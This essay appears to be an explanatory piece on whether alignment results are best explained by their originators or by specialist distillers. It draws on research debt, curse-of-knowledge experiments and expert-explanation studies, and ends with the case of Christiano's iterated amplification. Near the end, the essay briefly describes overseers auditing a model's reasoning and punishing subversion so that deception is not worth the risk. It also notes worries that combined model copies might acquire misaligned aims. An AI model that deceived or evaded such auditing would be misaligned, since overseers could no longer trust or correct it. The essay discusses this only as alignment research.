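# Who should explain alignment research, its authors or specialist explainers

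## The question, the roles and the main arguments

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and also the research on that problem. The results of this research include theorems, for instance that two definitions of a useful abstraction pick out the same thing. They also include research agendas, which argue that a certain line of work would make advanced systems safe and lay out the steps, and experiments, in which researchers train a model or study its internals. Most results appear as papers or long forum posts, but other researchers often cannot use them. A reader can check every line of a proof and still not know what the theorem is for. An agenda may rest on premises that its author has discussed with colleagues for years but never written down. Researchers may find an experiment easy to repeat but learn little from it, because they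 cannot tell which details of the set-up the finding depends on.

So somebody has to explain the result again, either the originator, who produced it, or a specialist whose main contribution is explaining other people's results. Alignment researchers call such a specialist a distiller and the work distillation, which means reworking an idea to make it easier to understand. (In machine learning, the word also means training one model to imitate another, which is unrelated.) The originator knows the idea best but may misjudge what readers don't know, and usually wants to start the next project. The distiller may write more clearly but understand the idea less well.

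Mathematics has had the same trouble for much longer. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston observed that one person can often explain a significant new theorem to another in the same subfield within minutes. A talk to a group of such people takes an hour, and the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages, which they need hours or perhaps days to understand. People in conversation draw, gesture and answer questions, whereas a writer translates ideas into symbols that the reader has to translate back. Readers from outside the subfield often cannot do this, and Thurston thought that the formal idioms frequently misled them. He was reporting his own experience, not measurements, but his observations are relevant to alignment because its readers come from machine learning, mathematics and philosophy, so many of them are outsiders to any given result.

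A subject can have complete proofs and still be hard to learn. One example is forcing, a technique Paul Cohen introduced in 1963 to show that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets. In *A beginner's guide to forcing*, Chow (2007) pointed out that numerous textbooks prove its basic theorems correctly and in full, but beginners still find it notoriously hard to learn. He called this an "open exposition problem", meaning that mathematicians know the result and can use it, but nobody has yet explained it so that students feel they could have found it themselves. He claimed only to have taken a step toward solving the problem.

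### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) gave alignment researchers their term for the backlog of badly explained ideas. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher and founder of the online journal Distill, wrote most of the essay, and Shan Carter illustrated it. The term is modelled on technical debt, the shortcuts that let programmers ship software sooner but make more work later. LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment work first appears, quotes the essay's four forms of research debt on its topic page *Distillation and pedagogy*: important ideas often have no good explanation, ideas stay in the rough state in which someone first had them, fields get stuck with the first notation anyone devised, and researchers face more papers than they can filter. Better prose alone will not fix rough ideas or poor notation, because these are defects in the ideas themselves.

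The essay's central concept is interpretive labour, the effort of getting an idea from one mind to another. Explainer and reader share it, and each can save effort at the other's expense. Let *a* be the effort that goes into an explanation, *b* the effort each reader spends understanding it, and *N* the number of readers. The total is then

*a* + *bN*.

Extra work on an explanation is worth doing whenever it reduces *bN*, the readers' total effort, by more than it adds to *a*, the explainer's effort. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, and saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours, which the essay rounds to 30. Alignment results have far smaller audiences, but the same reasoning applies. With 200 readers, saving each one three minutes makes up for ten more hours of writing.

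Olah and Carter apply the formula to a group of *N* researchers who are all trying to follow one another's work. Each member spends a fixed amount of effort explaining their own work and has to understand everyone else's, so the total effort for each member grows with the group. Past some size, people give up and specialise, and the field fragments.

The formula leaves out two things that matter for choosing an explainer. It uses a single *a*, as if everyone's time were equally valuable, and it assumes that every reader who makes the effort understands correctly.

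Olah and Carter argue that good explanations often transform an idea, which can take as much effort and deep understanding as the discovery did. They conclude that one textbook author cannot do this for a whole field, and that a field cannot hand the work to "less skilled non-experts". They require skill but leave open who has it, writing, "Research distillation doesn't have to be you, but it does have to be us." They argue from experience and do not compare explanations by experts with those by others.

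They also explain why so little distillation happens. In their view, most good researchers neglect it because it isn't worth diverting energy from new results, not because they want to hide behind obscurity. People who would like to specialise in explaining find no career path and little recognition. Distill was partly an attempt to provide that recognition. Distill's editors (2021) wrote in *Distill Hiatus*, which announced that the journal would stop for at least a year, that they no longer believed in that theory. They had concluded that the main obstacle was the effort such articles take and the unusual combination of scientific and design skill they demand. If Oderinwale (2025) is right in *Distilling Research at Scale* that explanation has fallen behind the volume of new knowledge, the debt has not shrunk since.

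### Independent and adjunct distillers

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, applied the idea to alignment in *Call For Distillers* (2022). He started from the premise that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible. Even those who write well lose time over it, as he had when one of his posts was delayed by about two months. He proposed two jobs for other people.

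| | Independent distiller | Adjunct distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Works from | Published research, without regular contact with the originator | Direct work with one researcher or a small team |
| Adds | Motivation and intended applications; new examples; the intuitive story behind an argument and how it fits the applications | Regular write-ups with examples and intuitions; time saved for the team; a clearer view of the research for outsiders; examples that speed up the research itself |
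| Particular skill | Doing all of this without much help | Writing decent things quickly and often, without perfectionism |
| Likely bottleneck | Inventing examples and finding the core story in the mathematics | Finding a researcher or team to work with |
| Wentworth's example | Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment | Mark Xu, who wrote up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano |

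Both kinds of distiller need to come up with intuitive examples while reading or discussing mathematics, find the story in an argument, and write and draw well. Wentworth also wanted them to do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither has to spend much effort. In Olah and Carter's terms, distillers would take on interpretive labour from both sides.

An adjunct who misunderstands something will probably find out at the next meeting. Wentworth's description of the independent role doesn't include having the originator read the draft, so a misunderstanding there can be published uncorrected. But good adjuncts will tend to leave. Wentworth believed that Xu had become an adjunct in order to do technical research later, and he expected that path to be common.

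The following month, *How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022), another LessWrong post, raised a sharper objection. It argued that calls and prize money assume a supply of people who can already explain well. According to the post, basically nobody knows how to do this reliably, the skill is hard to learn alone, and encouragement by itself would bring mediocre explanations. Wentworth replied that he broadly agreed and that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck. The distillation posts that followed his call were indeed uneven in quality. He did think that funders could spot great explainers more easily than great researchers, since explainers' work is public and people outside the specialism can read it. He warned that readers can falsely believe they have understood, and he suggested making them use what they had supposedly learned.

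### Four answers

The case for authors explaining their own research starts with their greater knowledge of it. Olah and Carter note that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than any they have made public. An outsider who works from the paper has only the less developed version. Thurston described how, over a generation, newcomers take the written record more literally than its authors did, and the formalism gradually displaces the thinking behind it. Explaining also tests the author's own understanding, because difficulty in explaining an idea is often a sign of not yet understanding it. A mathematician made this point in the comments under Wentworth's post by comparing two fields. Arithmetic geometers expect authors to explain themselves thoroughly, while in enumerative geometry incomplete explanations are standard. Enumerative geometry sometimes moves faster, but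 it has problems later, when gaps in the foundations cause trouble or an important point turns out to lie in details that nobody wrote down.

These are good reasons to have originators write a careful account of what they did, but weaker reasons to have them write the text newcomers learn from. Someone who has worked on an idea for years may no longer see what newcomers don't know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge and have studied it in experiments.

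Those who favour specialists can also use that last point. In Drossbucket's *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), Lucy Keer, a programmer who had left physics after her thesis, describes distillers as people with a different temperament, who go back and forth over an idea because they want to understand it and care little about who got there first. In the comments she adds that once she has an intuition, it quickly comes to seem obvious or boring, and writing it down becomes unpleasant. She suspects that a mathematician whose site she admires stayed keen because he began it while still a student. If she is right, the best time to explain an idea is just after learning it, which for its originator was long ago. Specialists also get more practice at explaining, and each hour of it they take over gives researchers another hour for research.

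Keer's observation also applies to specialists. A distiller who stays with one topic will come to find it obvious, so her argument favours recent learners over permanent staff. But recent learners are the people most likely to have the idea slightly wrong. A commenter under the exposition post described the resulting failures. Some explainers produce "very popular but misleading explanations", and others write texts that experts admire but beginners can't follow.

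Several people who commented on Wentworth's call rejected the division between research and distillation. One argued tentatively that distillation is not a separate activity, because researchers also read something, get confused and work their way out, but mostly don't write up how they did it. Someone who sets out to teach an idea may also discover a mistake in the original, which is a research finding. Another commenter thought the word "distillation" fits fields that produce theorems, which are possibly badly written up but hard to dispute. Much conceptual alignment work is instead a running argument, with objections, clarifications and retractions spread over papers, posts and talks, so it is unclear what would set distilling apart as an activity. Chow's idea of an open exposition problem also supports rejecting the division, since he treats explaining forcing as an unsolved problem.

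One commenter advised rewarding good teaching even when the content is unoriginal, urging anyone who has just stopped being confused to write down how, and asking active researchers whether a pause for explanation would be worth the delay. The commenter had spent most of five months explaining their own research and suspected that they had learned more from writing the explanations than anyone would from reading them. Someone replied under the same post that many people who hope to do alignment research would not be very effective at it, and might achieve more by explaining. This is an argument from comparative advantage, and it holds even if explaining and discovering draw on the same abilities, because it can still be best to divide the work when one person's time is scarcer.

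The remaining answer is that the originator and a specialist should explain the work together. The best argument for this is Thurston's account of conversation. A specialist who can ask questions learns in minutes what a paper conveys slowly or not at all, and the originator learns from the questions what the paper left out. Distill worked roughly like this. Greydanus (2020), describing his experience of publishing there in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, recalls that the editors spent a lot of time teaching him how to make the article good. For a conference paper he imagined explaining his results to one of his professors, and for Distill to a smart undergraduate. He later helped draft the editors' statement on Distill's hiatus, so he is a sympathetic source.

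Distill's volunteer editors spent more than 50 hours each on some early articles, helping with diagrams, style and structure, which they compared to writing a short article of their own. The writers already understood their results and needed help communicating them, which is evidence that deep understanding is not the only thing in short supply. The editors burned out, and they also found it hard to coach authors whose work they might have to reject, a conflict that an adjunct distiller would not have.

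### An invented example of the costs

The figures that follow are made up, to show how the choice depends on whose time is scarce. An originator needs 80 hours to write an explanation of a result. A distiller needs 160, having to learn the result first, plus 8 hours of the originator's time for an author check. Let *w* be the worth of one originator hour, measured in distiller hours. The originator's version costs 80*w* and the distiller's costs 160 + 8*w*, so the distiller is the cheaper choice when

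80*w* > 160 + 8*w*, that is, when *w* > 160/72, or about 2.2.

At *w* = 2 the originator's total is slightly lower, at 160 against the distiller's 176. At *w* = 3 the distiller's total is lower, at 184 against 240, despite taking twice as long. Salaries are a poor guide to *w*, which depends on what the originator would otherwise do with the time. It may be close to 1 for a researcher between projects and 10 for the only person who can finish a certain proof. The author check hardly affects the threshold, which would be 2 without it.

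All this assumes that the two texts are equally good. A mistake that the check missed might lead each of 200 readers to spend 4 hours building on or arguing against a claim the originator never made. That wastes 800 hours, counting a reader's hour as equal to a distiller's. If the distiller's text is 7 percentage points more likely than the originator's to contain such a mistake, the extra expected loss is 56 hours, which cancels the distiller's advantage at *w* = 3. At 10 points the extra expected loss is 80 hours, and the distiller has the advantage only when *w* exceeds 3.3. With 1,000 readers and the same 10 points, *w* would have to exceed 7.8.

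On these terms, the check looks well worth doing. If it lowers the chance of a lasting mistake from 30% to 10%, it saves readers an expected 160 hours and takes the equivalent of 24 hours at *w* = 3.

Clarity, like error, can be measured in readers' time. The 56 hours saved by using a distiller come to 17 minutes for each of 200 readers, so the saving disappears if the distiller's text takes each reader 17 minutes longer to understand, and doubles if it takes 17 minutes less. The same calculation applies to joint work. If an editor adds 50 hours to the originator's 80, as Distill's editors did on some early articles, the readers recover the editor's time once each of them saves 15 minutes.

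Counting hours still overstates the case for the distiller because it leaves out how mistakes spread. People who learn an idea from a faulty explanation go on to write explanations of their own, and pass the mistake on to their readers.

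## What experiments show about experts as explainers

In the invented example, the choice between originator and distiller depended on how quickly readers understand each one's text and how often it misleads them. Psychologists and education researchers have studied related questions for decades, mostly with students as readers and with settled subjects such as medicine or basic electronics. They found that people who know something are poor judges of what others don't know. In several experiments, though, pupils learned more from experts than from people who knew less, at least when they were tested on using an idea in a new setting.

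### Judging what other people know

The phrase "curse of knowledge" comes from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, introduced it and credited Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. Economists usually assumed that a seller who knows more than a buyer can work out what the buyer will think. The three researchers doubted this and wrote down what a failure would look like. Let *X* be a number that people try to forecast, *I*₀ the information that a less-informed person has, and *I*₁ the same information plus something extra. The less-informed person's best forecast is E(*X* | *I*₀). Someone who has *I*₁ and wants to predict that forecast should set the extra information aside and arrive at E(*X* | *I*₀) too. Camerer and colleagues supposed that people instead arrive at

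*w* · E(*X* | *I*₁) + (1 − *w*) · E(*X* | *I*₀).

At *w* = 0 there is no curse, and at *w* = 1 people act as if everyone knew what they know.

To measure *w*, they first gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings, paying a dollar for every prediction within 10% of the truth. Two months later they showed other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and asked them to estimate the first group's average prediction. Thirty-two of these students, at the University of Chicago, worked alone for the same reward, and 13 of them learned the right answer after each guess. Two groups of nine at Wharton made their estimates while trading an asset that paid out whatever the first group had predicted.

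The better-informed students' estimates of the first group's predictions leaned toward the actual earnings, which the first group could not have known. Feedback did not reduce this bias. Trading cut it by about half, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Another 31 Chicago students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses scattered evenly around those predictions. The bias therefore came from knowing the earnings, not from the task itself.

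Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, illustrates how this may happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. According to the report, an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Readers who know the 1980 figure will take this remark for the obvious clue because it explains the rise, while others will see one remark among many. Similarly, when authors reread their own paper, the sentence on which the argument depends stands out to them, and they may not notice that it has no more emphasis on the page than the sentences around it.

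Camerer and colleagues tested only predictions, but they concluded from their results that people who overestimate how widely others share their expertise will find it hard to pass on and will see less need to try.

In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had participants study trivia questions over several rounds and estimate, each time, what percentage of novices would know the answers. They distinguished calibration, which is getting the overall percentage right, from resolution, which is telling which questions are harder than others. Resolution probably matters more to an explainer, who has to decide where to slow down. Tullis and Feder found that learning made participants worse judges of what others knew, and they attribute this to a loss of useful cues, not to people leaning too heavily on their own experience. Struggling with a question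 shows a person that it is hard, and they lose that evidence once they can answer it immediately. Earlier work that Tullis and Feder review suggests that warning people about the problem doesn't help.

This fits Keer's remark about how quickly an intuition starts to seem obvious. A distiller can note down each confusion while learning a result. An originator could have done the same, but at that stage was usually trying to find out whether the result was true.

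The best-known demonstration of misplaced confidence comes from Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation, *The rocky road from actions to intentions*. Newton asked people to tap out a familiar tune, such as "Happy Birthday", while a listener tried to name it. According to the writer Ian Leslie's newsletter, the tappers predicted that listeners would name 50% of the tunes, but listeners named only 3 of 120, or 2.5%. The tappers presumably had the melody in their heads, while the listeners heard only knocks. Because all the tappers knew their tunes, the experiment does not compare people who know more with people who know less. Tapping also conveys far less than prose, so the twentyfold error does not show how large the error would be in a written explanation.

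Speech helps, but less than speakers think. The Chicago psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had 40 pairs of people communicate sentences the speakers knew were ambiguous. In nearly half the cases where speakers thought their listener had understood, the listener had not, according to a university news report by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*.

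In 1999, Pamela Hinds tested whether the error gets worse with expertise. She asked people to predict how long a beginner would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to a summary by OpenSesame, a company that sells training courses, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Her study is more relevant than the tapping study to the choice between an originator and a distiller, because she compared people with different amounts of knowledge. But she too measured predictions about learners, and a person can badly misjudge how long beginners will need and still write the text they learn most from.

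### Pupils taught by experts and by beginners

Two years after the phone study, Hinds, Michael Patterson and Jeffrey Pfeffer had experts and beginners teach an electronics task, then tested their pupils to compare the explanations. According to zenlex, in *Expertise*, a programmer's blog post about the paper, the instructors recorded videos, so pupils couldn't ask questions. Lachner and Nückles (2013), summarising the results in *Experts’ Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, say that pupils of the less expert instructors did better on tasks close to the one they had learned (near transfer), while pupils of the experts did better on tasks that apply the same principles in a different setting (far transfer).

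The title *Bothered by Abstraction* suggests how Hinds and her co-authors explained the result. Experts talk about principles, which are little use to someone connecting particular wires now but more use to someone who later faces a different circuit.

Lachner and Nückles examined the experts' advantage more closely. They gave each of 68 medicine and biology students, most in their first semester, one of four texts about bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. Cardiologists with at least 15 years' experience had written two of the texts, and fifth-year medical students had written the other two. The texts averaged 157 words, and the students had 25 minutes to study while thinking aloud. They then answered nine multiple-choice questions about the facts and two open questions that required them to apply what they had learned. The open questions asked why endocarditis can lead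 to cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, and whether it can cause a stroke.

Readers of the cardiologists' explanations scored 5.44 out of 9 on the open questions, and readers of the medical students' explanations scored 3.63, a gap of about one standard deviation. Their average scores on the facts were 4.76 and 4.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had gained only about a point since a test they took before reading. Lachner and Nückles report that Boekhout and colleagues found the same pattern with worked examples in 2010. Examples written by experts helped novices more on transfer but no more on facts.

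In recordings of the students thinking aloud, readers of the medical students' texts spent 51% of their remarks restating what they had just read, against 33% for readers of the cardiologists' texts. The cardiologists' readers more often connected the text to something they already knew (20% of remarks against 11%). They also said more often that they didn't understand (22% against 16%), though that difference was not statistically significant.

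In an earlier experiment, Lachner and Nückles looked for what gives experts' texts their advantage. Experts leave out more details, and their texts are more coherent. The researchers measured coherence by drawing each text as a network of concepts and counting the separate pieces. In one pair they use as an illustration, the expert linked all 24 of their concepts, while the student's 52 concepts formed eight separate pieces. Coherence accounted for the experts' advantage on transfer, and leaving out details made no difference.

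The gap of one standard deviation overstates what a reader would gain from a typical expert, because Lachner and Nückles chose texts from opposite extremes of coherence, the quality they thought was important. For the 68 students, they picked the two most coherent expert texts from a larger collection, with one and three pieces, and the two least coherent student texts, with eight pieces each. Four texts about one disease, by a handful of writers, are also a small basis for a claim about experts in general.

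Lachner and Nückles's finding about coherence is more useful here than their comparison of cardiologists and students. If readers benefit because a text connects its concepts, then a distiller who connects them should do about as well as an expert. Lachner and Nückles conclude instead that expertise is an essential prerequisite for effective explanations. But their experiment included no non-expert who wrote coherently, so it didn't test whether expertise is needed for anything besides coherence.

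In *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson asked more generally whether the best performers give the best advice. Across four studies with 8,693 adults, people played a game after reading advice from earlier players. The first study had more than 1,100 participants and used a word game called Word Scramble, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. Recipients believed the best players' advice had helped more, although nobody had told them how well their advisers had played. The best players had given more advice, and the recipients apparently mistook quantity for quality.

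These results are consistent with those on heart disease. A cardiologist's skill depends on knowing how the parts of the circulation affect one another, but someone can be quick at a word game without knowing any principle they could teach. Young (2022), in *Top performers don’t always provide the best advice*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, notes that the researchers tested only short-term gains and that performance may matter more in other fields. Alignment research probably involves both sorts of ability. Coming up with a promising conjecture may be partly a knack that researchers can't describe, but a proof or a mechanism has a structure they can explain.

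The studies also agree that a reader's impression of an explanation is weak evidence of its value. The game players overrated the longer advice, and the cardiologists' readers learned more than the others even though they voiced confusion at least as often. A forum post that many readers praise as clear may therefore not be the one that taught them most. Wentworth's suggestion of making readers use what they have supposedly learned is a better test.

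### Steps that experts leave out

Experts may also leave out steps because they don't know they take them. According to a 1991 report from the US National Academies, people learning a physical skill such as tennis or weaving can see how an action leads to its result, whereas in complex mental tasks observers cannot see the expert's reasons, and the expert may be unable to state them. To coach a beginner well, the expert may also need to know what that beginner currently understands.

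Research on expert perception suggests how experts come to leave steps out of their explanations. The National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000) describes electronics technicians who could reproduce large parts of a complicated circuit diagram after viewing it for a few seconds, because they saw several components as a single unit. A technician who sees a group of parts as one unit will tend to describe it as one, and the beginner then has to work out what is inside. Mathematicians do the same when they write that a result follows "by a standard argument".

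Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for recovering the steps that experts leave out. A trained interviewer takes an expert through specific cases and asks what the expert noticed at each point, what they decided and what else they considered. The interviewer turns the answers into a written procedure, and the expert corrects it. Often the interviewer repeats this with several experts, since one may mention a step that another skips. The interviewer doesn't have to know the subject well, and inexperience can help, because an outsider is more likely to ask about a step that every insider takes for granted.

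*Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online review of research on how people carry skills from one setting to another, classes methods of this kind as expensive but effective. Somebody has to interview the experts and build a curriculum before the first trainee benefits. In Olah and Carter's formula, *a* is very high, so the method is worthwhile when *N* is large, as in medicine or the armed forces, but rarely for one theorem with 200 readers. It also suits procedures better than propositions. Readers can learn what a theorem states without an interview, but they may need one to learn how its author decides whether it applies to a given system. Interviews with alignment researchers can bring out some of this knowledge at much lower cost.

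### Authors' summaries and editors' digests

Scientific publishing provides a large comparison between authors who explain their own work and specialists who explain it with the authors' help. Several journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS), an open-access publisher, require authors to submit a non-technical summary of 150 to 200 words. The journal eLife selects some articles for a "digest", which expert editors write from the article and the author's answers to their questions. In *Making Science Simple*, Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected both kinds of summary to train software that writes lay summaries, and measured how the two kinds differ.

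| | PLOS, written by authors | eLife, written by editors with authors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 27,525 | 4,828 |
| Average length of summary | 176 words | 348 words |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade: abstract | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade: summary | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Coleman-Liau grade: abstract | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Coleman-Liau grade: summary | 15.9 | 12.5 |
| Summary sentences giving background | 58% | 55% |
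| Summary sentences giving results | 18% | 18% |

The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. PLOS authors, writing for a public that includes non-scientists, lowered the grade by about a quarter of a year from their own abstracts, while the eLife editors lowered it by more than four and a half years. The editors also did better on two measures of how common the words are.

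The authors did consider their audience. They gave over half of their sentences to background, compared with 35% in their abstracts, and cut the share for results by about half. The editors divided their sentences in almost exactly the same way, so both groups chose similar content but worded it differently.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula makes it possible to be more specific:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

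Both kinds of summary average about 22 words per sentence in the data that Goldsack and colleagues report, so sentence length accounts for perhaps 0.15 of the 3.8 grades between them. Nearly all the rest has to come from word length, which differs by about a third of a syllable per word. The editors replaced technical terms. In an eLife digest that Goldsack and colleagues use as an example, "SARS-CoV-2" became "the virus that causes COVID-19". The curse of knowledge would lead an author to miss this sort of change, because the technical term is an ordinary word to the author.

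The comparison is limited because the two sets of summaries describe different articles in different journals, and PLOS authors had half the space, so they had less room to explain terms. The formulas use only counts, so shuffling the words within each sentence would not change a text's grade. Goldsack and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the digests better. They also cannot separate the effect of the editors' practice from that of the authors' answers, because every digest had both. The figures are therefore poor evidence about specialists working alone. They are better evidence that authors who try to simplify without help change their vocabulary much less than they could.

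### Research results and readers who are nearly experts

Readers of alignment research are seldom novices. Many have degrees in mathematics or computer science and have read other work on the subject, but the curse of knowledge probably affects explanations written for them too. In the earnings experiment, the students had similar backgrounds to those whose predictions they had to guess, and knew only one more number per company. Similarity may even make things worse. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), a study from the University of Chicago, concludes that the illusion of understanding grows as two languages become closer, and attributes the growth to the closeness itself. Neighbouring research fields share vocabulary in much the same way. A reader with no background would have to ask what "distillation" means in a post about alignment, but a machine learning researcher already has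 a meaning for the word and may never discover that the author had another in mind.

It is much less certain that the experts' advantage carries over to alignment research. The cardiologists had spent at least 15 years in a field that generations of doctors had already organized. Someone who has just proved a theorem about abstraction, or proposed a new way to train AI systems, may have the idea only in the rough form that Olah and Carter describe, with the connections still missing. Whoever writes the first good explanation then has to work out those connections. Students wrote the weaker texts in the Freiburg experiment, but a distiller may be a trained mathematician who has spent months on the result and understands some of its context better than the originator does.

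The difference Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer found between nearby and distant tasks may be the most practical guide, though it rests on one study of electronics. For readers who want to rerun an experiment or check a proof line by line, a careful walk-through by someone who recently did it for the first time may be best. Readers who want to know whether the idea bears on a problem of their own need the principles and the links between them, which the person with the deepest understanding is more likely to supply. A field can have both kinds of text for the same result.

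Guidance that helps novices can also hinder people who know more, because it duplicates guidance that their own knowledge already gives them. Education researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. *The expertise reversal effect in prompting focused processing of instructional explanations*, which describes an experiment with 71 university students, sets out this account and applies it to prompts that steer a reader's attention. Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues, in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, taught the analysis of electrical circuits in three formats. They found no difference between the formats overall, but students with little prior knowledge gained most from seeing an example before each problem, while those with more gained most from a different format. A digest that spends half its sentences on background could therefore bore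 or even hinder a specialist. In alignment, one reader may be an expert on neural networks and a beginner in decision theory, and the next reader the reverse, so no single level of detail suits both.

The experiments provide the least evidence about mistakes, which mattered most in the invented example of costs. Lachner and Nückles scored how well explanations held together, and Goldsack and colleagues scored how hard the summaries were to read. Neither team measured how often the human authors got the subject wrong. A fifth-year student's mistake about endocarditis would be easy to catch, since any cardiology textbook covers the disease and thousands of doctors know it. But the researcher who produced a new alignment result may be the only person who can recognise a plausible error in an explanation of it. A coherent but wrong explanation could then be more dangerous than a muddled one,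 because readers who understand it well will go on to apply it.

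## Iterated amplification: an outsider's account with the originator's corrections in it

An explainer's mistakes are hard to study because they are usually either corrected before publication or never identified. Iterated amplification is a useful exception. Paul Christiano proposed it as a way to train powerful AI systems that try to do what people want, and several people have tried to explain it, mostly while he worked at OpenAI. Chi Nguyen, a newcomer, published *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) with Christiano's comments next to the sentences he objected to.

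### The proposal

Suppose a company wants to train a good personal assistant but can't write down exactly what that means. Ajeya Cotra describes two unsatisfactory options in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). If the company rewards the system for results, the system may find better methods than any person knows, but those results are only a stand-in for what people want, and the most effective way to achieve them could be disastrous. Training the system to copy a person's judgement is safer but keeps it at roughly that person's level.

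Christiano's idea is to keep improving what the system copies. It works in rounds:

1. A trusted person, the overseer *H*, trains a model *A*[0] to do the task roughly as *H* would.
2. *H* takes on harder questions by splitting them among many copies of *A*[0] and combining the answers. In Cotra's example, one copy finds a time for the client's meetings, another chooses lunch and another balances the budget. The team is slow and expensive but makes better decisions than *H* alone. This step is amplification.
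3. A new model, *A*[1], learns to reproduce the team's decisions quickly and cheaply. This step is distillation in the machine-learning sense, not the explaining of research.
4. *H* forms a new team with copies of *A*[1], the team's decisions train *A*[2], and so on.

In symbols,

*A*[*n* + 1] = Distill(Amplify(*H*, *A*[*n*])).

A commenter under Cotra's post worked out how ability could grow if each model imitated its team perfectly. The example starts with a useless model, *A*[0], and gives *H* two copies of the latest model in every round. *A*[1] matches one person, because *H* had no useful help. *A*[2] matches *H* plus two such models, or three people, and *A*[*n*] matches 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. Real imitation would lose some ability each time, and Nguyen notes that a round is only useful when amplification adds more ability than distillation takes away.

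Most explainers compare the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It picks moves by a slow search through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests promising ones. The network then trains to predict what the search chose, and the next search uses the improved network. The search corresponds to amplification and the network's training to distillation.

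The scheme is only a template, because nobody knows how to carry out either step safely. Cotra names three conditions it probably needs. Training must not give the new model aims that the team didn't have, combining many copies must not produce such aims, and some people must be able to solve arbitrarily hard problems given enough time, memory and helpers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, disputed the second condition in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He argued that good people operating the pieces of a machine that none of them understands don't make the machine good, so something more than the goodness of the parts has to keep the whole aligned. Christiano replied that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and that he hopes to combine weak agents without adding such pressures. He thought the real disagreement was about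 how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

### The earlier explanations

Christiano set out the proposal on his own blog and knew his posts were hard to follow. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He warned entrants that the ideas "have not been articulated clearly" and that he probably wouldn't have time to engage much with most objections. He awarded $2,000 to a post that he classed as clarifying his views, not as a new criticism. Newcomers also had to learn his vocabulary. A wiki page on *Iterated amplification* has at least 20 entries for terms he often uses, including "informed oversight", "reward engineering" and "optimization daemons".

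Cotra's summary appeared as a guest post on Christiano's blog. In *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra* (March 2018), habryka recommended it to LessWrong readers as very understandable. The summary later became part of the LessWrong series on iterated amplification, so the series included an outsider's account alongside Christiano's own posts.

Cotra's summary also contained a misleading statement that Christiano knew about. It assumed that the first model, *A*[0], reaches nearly human ability. When a commenter raised this, Christiano answered that he would probably correct it, but another reader later reported that neither published copy had changed. A reader who believes the statement will conclude that the proposal can't begin until someone has built a near-copy of a person, and may dismiss it for that reason. Yudkowsky, who gave Cotra's summary as one of the two descriptions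 he was answering, called faithful imitation of a human "a pretty huge ask". Christiano replied that he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. But Yudkowsky had also discussed the scheme with Christiano at length, so he may not have got the idea from the summary.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) went deeper. Zhu had been very confused about the agenda, compared confusions with other people and went back to Christiano many times. The FAQ has 29 questions, most of them in the voice of a sceptic, and the answers give Zhu's understanding of Christiano's views. One answer addresses the belief that the agenda is only repeated imitation in the manner of AlphaGo Zero. According to Zhu, most of the safety is supposed to come from the amplified team occasionally examining a new model's reasoning in great depth, like a tax auditor, and punishing anything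 subversive so severely that deception isn't worth the risk.

Christiano found serious errors in Zhu's drafts and asked him to fix them. He endorsed the final text as a reasonable representation of his views, though he would have put many small points differently. One reader wrote that the FAQ was the first thing that made the whole agenda clear to them, and a major reason they came to work on it. This is better evidence than praise for clarity alone, because the reader went on to use what they had learned.

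By 2019 there was also a YouTube video by Robert Miles and a long podcast interview with Christiano. Nguyen still thought that no explanation was both easy to understand and complete. She found Christiano's own posts difficult. Cotra's summary and Miles's video were easy, but limited in scope and detail. Zhu's FAQ clarified important points without showing how they fit into the whole agenda, and the podcast conveyed some intuitions but wasn't comprehensive. Zhu himself had written that the FAQ wasn't meant as an introduction, and he sent newcomers to Cotra's summary.

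### What Christiano corrected

Nguyen wrote her account in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. She had no background in machine learning, computer science or AI safety, and spent about four weeks on the account. She meant to restructure and correct the text, but a year later she hadn't, and she published it as it was.

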